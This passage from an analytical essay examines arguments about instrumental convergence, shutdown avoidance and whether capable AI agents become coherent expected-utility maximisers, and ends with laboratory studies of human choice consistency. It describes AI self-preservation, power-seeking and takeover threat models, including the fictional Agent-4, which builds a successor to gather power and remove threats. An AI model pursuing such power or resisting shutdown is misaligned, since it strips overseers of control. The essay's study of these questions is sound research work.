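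Thorstad tests the reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has two corners, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 of every 102 cases. If we should therefore expect most agents to go there, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If we shouldn't, presumably because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states alone isn't enough to predict how agents will treat shutdown.

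A defender of the theorem could accept that similar states have similar values and still expect most agents to avoid shutdown. Hardly any goal depends on which sheep the agent counts, but many depend on other differences between the worlds a working agent could bring about. This argument is plausible, but it relies on a claim about the world that does not follow from the theorem.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled values reveal much about an actual agent. He gives a score of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping those scores would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes most of the shuffled versions of him criminals, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. He argues that a superintelligence with imperfect training would likewise learn that shutting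 itself down is better than disempowering humanity. People who worry about AI takeover would dispute this, because they doubt that training reliably instils the right values.

### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are all called instrumental convergence. "Goal Realization" is the claim that some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The case for expecting a catastrophe depends on this last claim, but many arguments establish only that power is useful.

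Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act is useful for a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. A useful act makes success more likely, but the comparison can't always be with doing nothing. For example, if an employer rejects anyone who follows up, an applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing is useful here, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

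For almost any goal, enormous resources would be more useful than none. But that is alarming only if agents often have to choose between the two. It would be much more alarming if enormous resources were always more useful than moderate ones, but for many goals they aren't. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, by contrast, can always use another computer. Even an agent with a modest goal might want spare resources in case something goes wrong. Sharadin answers this kind of reply by arguing that nobody has shown that most of a superintelligence's goals would need extreme resources, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without our knowing what the goals are.

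Even if something would help an agent reach a goal, the agent may not pursue it, because agents usually want more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same point to self-preservation. Staying switched on might help with one of an agent's goals and harm the others, so we can't tell whether the agent is likely to try to stay on unless we know something about its goals and how much each one matters to it. The objection is weaker if the agent has only one goal, since it then has to consider only the risks of the attempt and the resources it would use.

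An agent can pursue money or power without going to catastrophic lengths. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks an AI system would have to be very badly misaligned to go that far. Such a system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh any harm.

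He accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he expects such mistakes to shrink as systems learn from broader data. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system that can explain in conversation why an act is wrong may still do it when working as an agent.

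Some defenders of instrumental convergence have tried to argue for it without assuming a distribution over goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system whatever its goal, and derives this from premises about the system's persistence. The argument avoids Gallow's objection that nobody has specified how to draw the goals. But it gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and the paper acknowledges that it therefore doesn't predict what a system will do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the philosophical critics, whose arguments don't remove the safety concern but do change the "empirical burden". If theory can't establish how strong these tendencies are, researchers will have to measure them in real systems.

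### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation more than any other item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require even goal preservation. By rationality they mean taking suitable means to whatever ends one has, since Bostrom's thesis relies on this kind of rationality.

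A critic on LessWrong simplifies one of Southan, Ward and Semler's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer has the goal, and she stops painting. By their account, she never fails to take the required means to a goal she has at the time.

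The critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection and answer that the goal can fail only after Marian has given it up. But the critic thinks it is irrational to neglect a necessary means, whether or not a failure comes later. The critic seems to me right about anyone who wants the wall itself to be blue, because the wall will be unfinished on the second day whatever Marian wants by then.

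Another participant in the discussion traced the disagreement to how an agent scores the future. If it scores every future outcome by the goal it has today, it will usually rate losing that goal as very bad. If it scores each moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment, it has no reason to protect today's goal, and would do best to switch at once to one that is very easy to satisfy. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the standard argument that a maximiser would never knowingly alter its utility function. That argument assumes the agent judges the future by its present function.

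In the same discussion, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely, and that there may be other reasons to expect an AI system to keep its goals. The claim is only that dropping a goal is not irrational, and it isn't meant to predict what agents will do. The timing problem therefore gives us little reason to expect AI systems to drop their goals.

The timing problem also matters little for an expected-utility maximiser, which by definition scores all outcomes with one fixed function. Such an agent will normally protect that function, but a system whose goal is to make paperclips might give up that goal if its owners would otherwise discover it and switch the system off. The timing problem matters more for agents that have goals but aren't expected-utility maximisers. Very capable agents may or may not be among them.

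## Arguments that capable agents become coherent

Gallow's calculations begin with an agent that already maximises expected utility. Many AI researchers expect very capable agents to be like this because they think any other agent risks losing things it wants and getting nothing in return. Their reasoning, which they call the coherence argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent prefers some outcomes to others.
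2. If no utility function fits its preferences, some series of choices will leave it with less of something it wants and no more of anything else.
3. A capable agent will notice that it is open to such losses and will want to avoid them.
4. It will therefore change the preferences that cause the trouble.
5. It will go on making changes until a utility function fits its preferences, and from then on it will choose as an expected-utility maximiser does.

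*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists two ways that agents could become more coherent other than by changing themselves. The developers or the selection process that produce the agent may favour more coherent versions, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a reason to expect developers to favour coherence. A tangled mind is probably inefficient and sometimes self-defeating, so engineers who untangle it to point it at a goal will also make it more capable.

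An agent can remain open to a loss for a long time without changing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives rough conditions for such an agent to reform itself. It must be able to detect the flaw, which may lie in a logical relation among all of its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the repair a priority. The agent must also see the loss as a reason to change, when it could instead conclude that losing the money was good because it approved of every exchange. Finally, it must be able to alter its own preferences. The port system might meet the other conditions and still not change, if its developers froze its network after training.

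### Shah's twitching creature

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect expected-utility maximiser for some function. One such function equals 1 if the creature does what it in fact does at every moment, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 if it does anything else.

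The same reasoning applies to an apparent money pump. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. If an agent may care about whole histories, no record of its choices can prove that it is incoherent. In that case, we can't infer what it will do, or that it will be dangerous, just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

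Grace replies that a pressure towards coherence can matter without making any behaviour impossible, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on what is going on inside it, and not only on what an outsider sees. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. The first couple are enjoying a chat, while the second are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the street, but we should expect the second one to drive off eventually.

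She applies this to an imaginary assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. This behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that values agreeing with salespeople. But if the assistant actually wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, then it is giving away money it would rather keep and has a reason to change.

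Grace guesses that an incoherent agent that changed its preferences would become a less conflicted version of itself. A creature that wavers over whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride dolphins or to perform one exact sequence of twitches. Once it settles on a price, it will waste less and so make more progress in one direction. By contrast, a company that replaces its chief executive every few weeks with someone who has different priorities spends much of its effort undoing earlier work.

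Some odd preferences would remain even in a coherent agent. An agent that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no inconsistency to fix. Its owner might still want to change that preference. If the owner refuses to trade thirteen blue balls for a red one, and the agent then trades fifteen because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have done worse than they could have.

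Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. In the comments on Grace's post, Shah accepted that an agent which already cares about fairly simple things has a reason to pursue them more consistently. He denied only that we can infer from a system's superintelligence that it cares about anything. His example was a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from stored knowledge, which might not care about anything in the relevant sense. Grace restated her claim as a move from having goals weakly to having them strongly, and they agreed that they didn't know how strong the force behind that move was.

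Ngo argued in the same discussion that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it, and that Grace's account of inner preferences ends up defining them by behaviour again. He compared utility to the "health points" of a computer game character. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that more are always better, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But a surgeon trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would lose sight of what makes a liver work. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should allocate care as if patients had health points would still be a great advance. Ngo accepted that such a number could help doctors decide whom to treat first. Both points seem right. A utility function may predict well enough which trades an agent will accept, and still be a poor guide to how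 the agent's conflicts arise or how it will resolve them.

### Do the theorems require a utility function?

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents the argument from circular preferences as one of a large family of "coherence theorems". In reply, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent must either behave as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose dominated strategies.

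The best-known candidate is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that a utility function fits an agent's preferences if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
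- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, the agent prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.

This theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose it money, but they don't constrain the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem does link expected utility to dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

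Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function fits their preferences.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer either side of the trade. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but not the dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make either trade, and it can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, if it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it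 refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

Thornley shows that this rule can't force the agent to take something it likes even less than the egg alone, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. If everything on offer later were worse than the egg and the dollar, the agent would have foreseen this and kept them.

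In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions. The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so Thornley, who rejects the argument for completeness, thinks they fail too. He also points out that Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, which may differ from what an advanced AI system will do.

Some defenders answer that Thornley has defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeat. Many such results exist, but they are partial, and together they don't establish that a capable agent will have a utility function.

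A better reply starts from what Thornley's rule leaves out. The rule considers only options that the agent has already turned down, so it wouldn't make Wentworth's pizza committee collect the free cent that it missed by refusing to swap pepperoni for mushrooms and back. To collect it, the committee would have to compare whole plans in advance and reject any plan that another one improves on at no cost to either member. This brings back something like a utility function. Suppose each member maximises its own expected utility, and the committee can toss a coin to choose between plans. A standard result in economics then shows that any plan with no free improvements left gets the highest score on some weighted average:

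score = w × pepperoni member's expected utility + (1 − w) × mushroom member's expected utility

An outsider could describe the committee as maximising that score. But the committee's preferences don't determine the weight w. It could choose a plan that fits a weight of 0.3 today, then start afresh with new pizzas tomorrow and choose one that fits 0.7. So an agent that wastes nothing within each plan may seem to have one goal during one plan and a different goal during the next.

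### The cost of avoiding every loss

Even if every departure from expected utility theory exposed an agent to some money pump, the agent might not find it worthwhile to correct them all. A trader can exploit circular preferences only by knowing about them and having the right goods to offer. Most swindlers have easier methods, such as lies, threats and better information about prices, and these work on expected-utility maximisers too. If the port system wants to stop losing money, it may do better to learn about shipping contracts than to look for circular preferences.

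The search also takes a lot of computation. Forty yes-or-no facts can describe about a trillion different outcomes, far too many to compare pair by pair. An agent could compare fewer outcomes by describing the world more crudely, but it would miss differences that matter to it.

An incoherent agent may have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor cannot keep all three preferences. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it will spend resources to replace C with A, even though the original agent prefers C.

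Company boards show that competition can leave inconsistent preferences in place for a long time. Three directors who each rank X, Y and Z consistently can still vote two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. Yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because these cycles rarely do them much harm.

The coherence argument could still hold in a weaker version, in which a capable agent tends to get rid of the losses it is likely to meet. The port system trades crane hours for berths every day, so any inconsistency in those trades would soon lead to losses. It may never have to compare a flooded quay with a ruined reputation, so its preferences about them could stay inconsistent for years.

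### Pseudo-agents and partial repairs

In 2022, Grace raised further doubts about how far the pressure for coherence would go. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function. All real agents are pseudo-agents, but some are much closer to being utility maximisers than others. A thermostat is a long way from being one, and a device that also controlled the windows would be a little closer. A system would be much closer if it kept a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

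Near the thermostat's end of the spectrum, Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that consists entirely of if-then rules. For example, if its body is in the hallway, it moves north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough rules, it could keep the house tidy, though it might fail in an unfamiliar one. It wouldn't look for strange new ways of tidying, and it would be under no pressure to become more coherent unless one of its rules happened to make it examine and change itself.

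Businesses have reasons to want something closer to a maximiser, because they could give it an objective and leave the planning to it. But if maximisers do harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers also have a reason to avoid full maximisers. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She imagines an economy full of systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but they don't try to manipulate everyone's brains, because their designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour.

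The tidying robot is a persuasive example because houses are fairly alike, so its designers can anticipate most of the situations it will face. They would find it much harder to write rules that cover ten years of running a port. A system that could invent responses to new situations would have an advantage there, and it might also invent ways to change itself.

Grace also points out that it is unknown how quickly the pressure for coherence would change a given system, and how coherent a system has to be before it can cause a disaster. Evidence that the pressure exists doesn't show that any system will become that coherent within a particular time. In her earlier post, Grace observed that hundreds of thousands of years had not made humans coherent, but added that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution a very long time.

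Even an agent that tries to fix its incoherent preferences may not succeed. In an example from Grace, an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides that they are equally good.

Suppose the agent will pay one cent for any fruit it prefers and will swap equally good fruits for nothing. A trader can exploit it both before and after the repair:

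| Trade | Before the repair | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana for apple | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Apple for pear | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Pear for orange | 1 cent | free |
| Orange for banana | free | free |
| Loss per round | 3 cents | 2 cents |

After the repair, the agent still goes in a circle. Grace calls the new preferences "exactly as incoherent" as the old ones, though the agent now loses a cent less per round. If it had instead decided that apples were better than pears, it would have broken the circle. Grace suspects that useless repairs are rarer than useful ones, but says she doesn't know.

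One answer is that a superintelligent system could repair many of its own flaws very quickly, so the end point matters more than any single repair. The process would stop when the system found nothing more it wanted to fix, and by then the system might well look coherent to us. But it could also stop because the remaining flaws are too hard to find or do too little harm to be worth fixing.

How much effort an agent puts into making itself more coherent may depend on its goals. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggests thinking of this self-repair as an investment. An agent with limited resources can use them to become more coherent or to pursue its goals as it is. A clever enough agent could permanently defeat a more coherent but less clever rival without repairing itself first. The more open-ended an agent's goals are, the more it gains from early repairs,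 because it benefits from them for longer.

### The demands of complex tasks

Another argument for coherence is that people want AI systems to carry out long projects, which require it. Building a new terminal at the port might take three years of permits, dredging, crane orders and hiring. A system that changed its mind every week about what it was building would never finish. In the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one participant argues that solving new problems by long chains of reasoning requires coherence over time, and that AI companies are explicitly trying to produce such coherence. Another adds that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be useless if the geniuses couldn't work together on long projects, whatever kind of AI they were.

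Another commenter imagines a capable system that picks an objective at random and then pursues it. To act effectively, the system would have to remember its choice. Otherwise it might pick a different objective the next day and achieve little despite its skill. This suggests that a system can't be very good at long tasks if its aims change at random while it works.

However, only the process as a whole must be coherent, and it may include much more than one mind. Dozens of AI agents could each design a small part of the terminal, using written plans to stay informed and automatic tests to reject anything that doesn't fit. No single agent would need to care whether the terminal opened. Human organisations similarly get much of their consistency from contracts, deadlines and inspections.

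The coherence may also end with the task. Two rival ports could use copies of the same model to take business from each other. Each copy might work steadily for years, but no single goal would explain what the model did at both ports, except perhaps "do what the instructions require". The task argument is a good reason to expect capable AI systems to be coherent while they are working on something, but a much weaker reason to expect the model to have a goal of its own that lasts from one job to the next.

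Defenders can answer that training on long tasks may leave lasting tendencies. A model that has finished thousands of simulated three-year projects may have learned to secure money and allies early, whatever the project. This habit wouldn't have to serve any final goal.

A further comment in the discussion distinguishes the ability to put many things together, which its author calls "absolute coherence", from how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. In the comment's example, a student who learns some new theorems from a textbook without connecting them to the rest of their mathematics can solve more problems, but their knowledge has become less integrated. Long tasks require absolute coherence. An agent can have a great deal of it and still waste many opportunities, just as a large company can build an airliner while its departments duplicate each other's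 work.

### A tiny share of dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are dynamical systems which only training can turn into optimisers. They add that, among all dynamical systems, those that act as optimisers of a fixed objective have "measure zero". Such systems exist, but a system chosen at random has zero probability of being one, just as a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a dartboard.

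*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which its author had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 write, replies that every interesting property has measure zero. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare, yet training produces language models that do both and also pushes them towards goal-directed behaviour.

Sohl-Dickstein agrees that all such properties are rare, and says this "is the point". Developers must work hard to get each one, including steady optimisation and the right goal. He expects smarter models to get better at pursuing the outcomes their developers trained them for. He asks what the remaining failures will look like, and notes that AI companies try to reduce total errors but don't try to control how many are consistent and how many are erratic.

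If everyone agrees on that, the measure-zero claim does little to settle the matter, because it applies equally to optimisers of the right goal, optimisers of the wrong goal, honest systems and good translators. To predict which properties a trained system will lack, we need to know how strongly training pushes towards each one.

Hägele and colleagues argue, more usefully, that random errors tend to accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. Suppose each step pushes a system off course by a random amount with variance v, independently of the other steps. After n steps without correction, the variance of the total error is n × v, so after 100 steps the typical distance from the right course is 10 times what it was after one.

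Now suppose that before each new push, the system notices how far off course it is and removes half of the deviation. Halving a deviation divides its variance by four, so the variance settles where:

variance = variance / 4 + v

The solution is 4/3 × v, so the typical deviation is only about 1.15 times the size of a single error, however many steps follow. Whether long tasks make an agent erratic therefore depends largely on whether it can notice and undo its errors. Hägele and colleagues point out that real actions are often irreversible. The port system can move a crane back but can't recall a ship that left yesterday with the wrong containers.

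### Gaining power before settling the goal

A mind with conflicting drives might also put off resolving the conflict. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes an AI researcher called Agent-4 that has many conflicting habits instead of a simple goal. To design its successor, Agent-4 has to ask which of its preferences are its real goals, and it leaves most of that question open. It builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats. Agent-4 can decide later what to do with the power and resources.

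Conflicting drives might agree on this because each can gain from it. We can treat the port system's crane habits and customs habits as two subagents that each control five million dollars and could turn it into a hundred million by pooling it. Each gains from the deal if it expects to receive more than five million. They don't have to agree on how to divide the money, because any split that gives each side between 5 and 95 per cent leaves both better off. This resembles Gallow's result that an agent with random desires tends to keep its options open, except that here the agent is waiting to find out what it wants.

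The example also shows how the agreement could fail. If one subagent controlled the money and the other expected to get less than 5 per cent, the second would refuse to cooperate. A subagent whose goal is to clear today's queue has no use for money next year. One whose goal is to be honest, or to obey the port's owners, might object to the methods, however large the reward. If the subagents exist only while the system is working on one task, they have no long-term future to bargain over. Subagents will agree to seek power only if enough of the influential ones are patient, have no objection to the methods and trust the others to share.

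Agent-4's solution, however, weakens the idea that a hot mess must remain one, since an incoherent system may be able to build a coherent one. Agent-4 would then have its own alignment problem, because it would need Agent-5 to keep protecting it. The scenario is fictional, so it shows how such an agreement might come about but not that it is likely.

### When an as-if objective makes predictions

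An as-if objective can fit an agent's past behavior without helping us predict what it will do next. For example, we can write the twitching creature's utility function only after watching it twitch, and we can't use that function to predict its next movement.

A count of possible records shows why the twitching creature's utility function is uninformative. Suppose a system makes 1,000 choices between two options. There are 2^1000 possible records of what it did, and a fully general language needs about 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no answers, to describe most of them. The creature's utility function is a description of this kind. But at most 2^50 goals can be stated in 50 bits, and if each implies a definite choice every time, together they fit at most one record in every 2^950. A short as-if objective that fits the system's record is therefore informative, because the match is very unlikely to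 be a coincidence.

An objective inferred from an agent's past choices can still fail to predict later ones. Robert, the hospital administrator, has rejected every option above $600,000 per life saved, so we can predict that he will turn down a scanner that costs $1 million per life saved. If he buys it, we inferred the wrong objective. But the prediction assumes that he will keep rearranging the budget as carefully as before. He never had a price in mind, so a different funding system might break the pattern.

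Pseudo-agents will often have as-if objectives that predict their behaviour only in familiar conditions. Assuming that Grace's rule-following robot wants a tidy house is a good way to predict what it will do in the rooms its designers had in mind, but it doesn't justify expecting the robot to hire a cleaner if its arm breaks. A utility maximiser with the same goal might hire one, so the two systems could behave identically until the arm breaks.

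The port's owners could run a similar check without waiting for an accident. Suppose they have concluded that their system acts as if it wants to keep the biggest shipping lines happy. The system might be responding to how much cargo a line brings, or only to the names of the three companies that have always brought the most. The owners can't tell which from five years of records if the same companies led throughout. In a simulator, they could give half of the largest line's trade to a small rival and see which line's ship the system unloads first.

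## Laboratory tests of consistency in human choices

People are the capable agents we know most about, and they have had plenty of chances to lose money by being inconsistent. If the coherence argument is right, they should be fairly consistent where inconsistency leaves them worse off, and more capable people should be more consistent. Like the port's owners, an economist who wants to check this can't observe a shopper's goal directly. The usual solution, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, is to watch what people choose as prices change and ask whether any single goal could explain all of the choices.

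### Two shopping trips that contradict each other

Suppose a woman has €12 to spend on coffee and tea on Monday and another €12 on Friday. On Monday a packet of coffee costs €1 and a packet of tea costs €2. On Friday the prices are the other way round. She spends all her money on both days, and buys these baskets:

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought on Monday: 2 coffee, 5 tea | €12 | €9 |
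| Bought on Friday: 5 coffee, 2 tea | €9 | €12 |

On Monday she could have bought the Friday basket and had €3 left for more coffee or tea. If she always likes having more, she must prefer the Monday basket. But on Friday she could have bought the Monday basket with €3 left over, so by the same reasoning she must prefer the Friday basket. No goal that depends only on how much coffee and tea she gets can explain both trips.

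A trader who knew her habits could turn them into a money pump. The trader would buy the Friday basket at Monday's prices for €9 and sell it to her at Friday's prices for €12, then buy the Monday basket at Friday's prices for €9 and sell it to her at Monday's prices for €12. The trader would make a profit of €6 on the €24 she spends.

Her choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Suppose someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that they like one basket at least as much as another. Under the axiom, they should never buy the second basket at prices where the first would have cost less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of choices from budget lines satisfies the axiom, there is a utility function that rises with the amount of each good and that all the choices maximise.

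Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The test avoids this problem by limiting what the shopper may care about. She can value coffee and tea in any proportion she likes, but she can't value tea more on Mondays, or like things because they are expensive. These limits mean that a sensible person can fail the test. If Monday was cold and Friday hot, she may have wanted different drinks. Laboratory experiments reduce this risk by collecting all of a person's choices in one sitting.

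Since hardly anyone is perfectly consistent, economists also measure how far a person's choices depart from the axiom. The most common measure, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, is based on how much we would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove the contradictions. If the woman had only €9 to spend each day, buying the basket she turned down would have left her with no money to spare. Her score is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Breaking one link is enough to remove a contradiction, so if one of her two mistakes had cost her less than the other, the smaller one would have set the score.

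### Twenty-five choices by 1,182 Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 members of an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. In the instructions' example, participants could choose 20 blue points and 41 red, 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, or any other combination on the line through these two, so each red point they gave up added about one and a half blue points. The rate changed from round to round. At the end, participants received 25 cents for each point they had earned in one randomly chosen round.

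The real participants scored 0.881 on average. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who picked a point at random on every line, and these scored 0.659 on average. Only about 5 per cent of the simulated participants scored above 0.925, while more than half of the real ones did. All of the simulated participants contradicted themselves, but nearly 23 per cent of the real ones never did.

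Scores varied widely, however. According to figures that Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, presented at a conference, the median was 0.930, but a tenth of participants scored 0.676 or less, close to the average for random choice. Participants with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, and those on low incomes 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes. The gap between old and young participants was the largest, at 5.1 points. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 on a harder version with 50 lines, though they differed from the Dutch panel in more than education.

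People who chose more consistently in the experiment also tended to be wealthier. A consistency score one standard deviation higher (about 0.14) was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The association barely changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for income in earlier years, which makes it less likely that consistent people were richer just because they had earned more. This doesn't show that consistency made them richer, but it suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

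These results favour the first of the three answers, that capable agents become consistent, though the differences between groups are modest. They also show that people can choose consistently and still choose badly. Someone who put every point in the blue account in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1, because their choices fit the goal of having as many blue points as possible. Yet both accounts were equally likely to count, so on many of the lines they would be buying the more expensive points for no reason. Twenty-nine participants almost always chose the same end of the line.

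To catch mistakes like this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each participant's choices with the colours of the accounts swapped. The copy is consistent with the original choices if the person treats two equally likely accounts alike, but contradicts them badly if the person always picks blue. On this stricter test the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

A person can also get a perfect score by following a simple rule, such as always putting the same number of points in each account. Choi and colleagues warn that when people use a rule to cope with a complicated task, the preferences we infer from their choices may not be their real ones. In that case, the goal that fits their choices is an as-if objective. A perfect score also doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility, which requires more than the axiom does. The test can't detect Thornley's preferential gaps, because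 participants had to pick one option on every line whether or not they preferred it to the others.

The test is even weaker evidence about whether a person has a single goal in life. Everything at stake in the experiment was measured in points, so participants only had to decide how much risk to take. The woman who has no common scale for her children, her garden and the cello could still divide points between two accounts with perfect consistency. We would need surveys and historical evidence to study whether people's lives as a whole serve one goal.

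### An experiment with schooling

We can't tell from the Dutch figures whether education makes people more consistent or whether consistent people stay longer in education. A trial in Malawi gives better evidence because it offered a year's tuition and a monthly cash stipend to a randomly chosen group of girls at secondary school. The follow-up sample consisted of 2,812 girls in the ninth and tenth grades, from 83 classrooms in 33 public schools, according to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies.

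Four years after the programme, researchers gave the young women choices similar to those in the Dutch experiment. Those who had been offered the support chose more consistently. The offer was made at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from traits that help people do well at school. The programme provided both money and lessons, so the money could also have contributed.

The difference remained when the researchers controlled for changes in the women's cognitive and other skills. If the programme had worked only by improving the women's reasoning, as measured by the tests, controlling for those changes should have removed most of the effect. Some of the consistency seems to have come from elsewhere, perhaps from practice at comparing options, which complicates any simple claim that intelligence produces coherence.

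### When a choice and a price disagree

Choosing from budget lines is an easy test of consistency, because participants perform the same task every time. People contradict themselves much more readily when asked the same question in two ways. In the late 1960s, psychologists offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a smaller chance of a large prize. In a pattern called preference reversal, many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick one, but named a higher price for the riskier one.

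Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* records part of a conversation from May 1968 with a man whose choices contradicted the values he gave. He had chosen the safer bet three times out of three, but he valued it at 400 points and the riskier bet at 550. Someone could therefore sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one, which he preferred, and then buy that back for 400. He would end up with neither bet and 150 fewer points than he started with.

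Lichtenstein pointed out the contradiction and proposed a money-pump game. She also pressed him to lower his price for the riskier bet, but he objected that this wouldn't be right, because the bet wasn't worth less. He could see the inconsistency, but each answer still seemed correct to him, and consistency alone was no basis for choosing which one to give up.

Economists were reluctant to believe that people who were trying to make money would behave like this. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott designed a series of experiments to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They offered participants real money, but the reversals hardly became rarer. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, they wrote that the findings, if taken at face value, suggest that people aren't optimising anything even in the simplest choices. On that reading,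 the reversals support the second answer, that agents are erratic.

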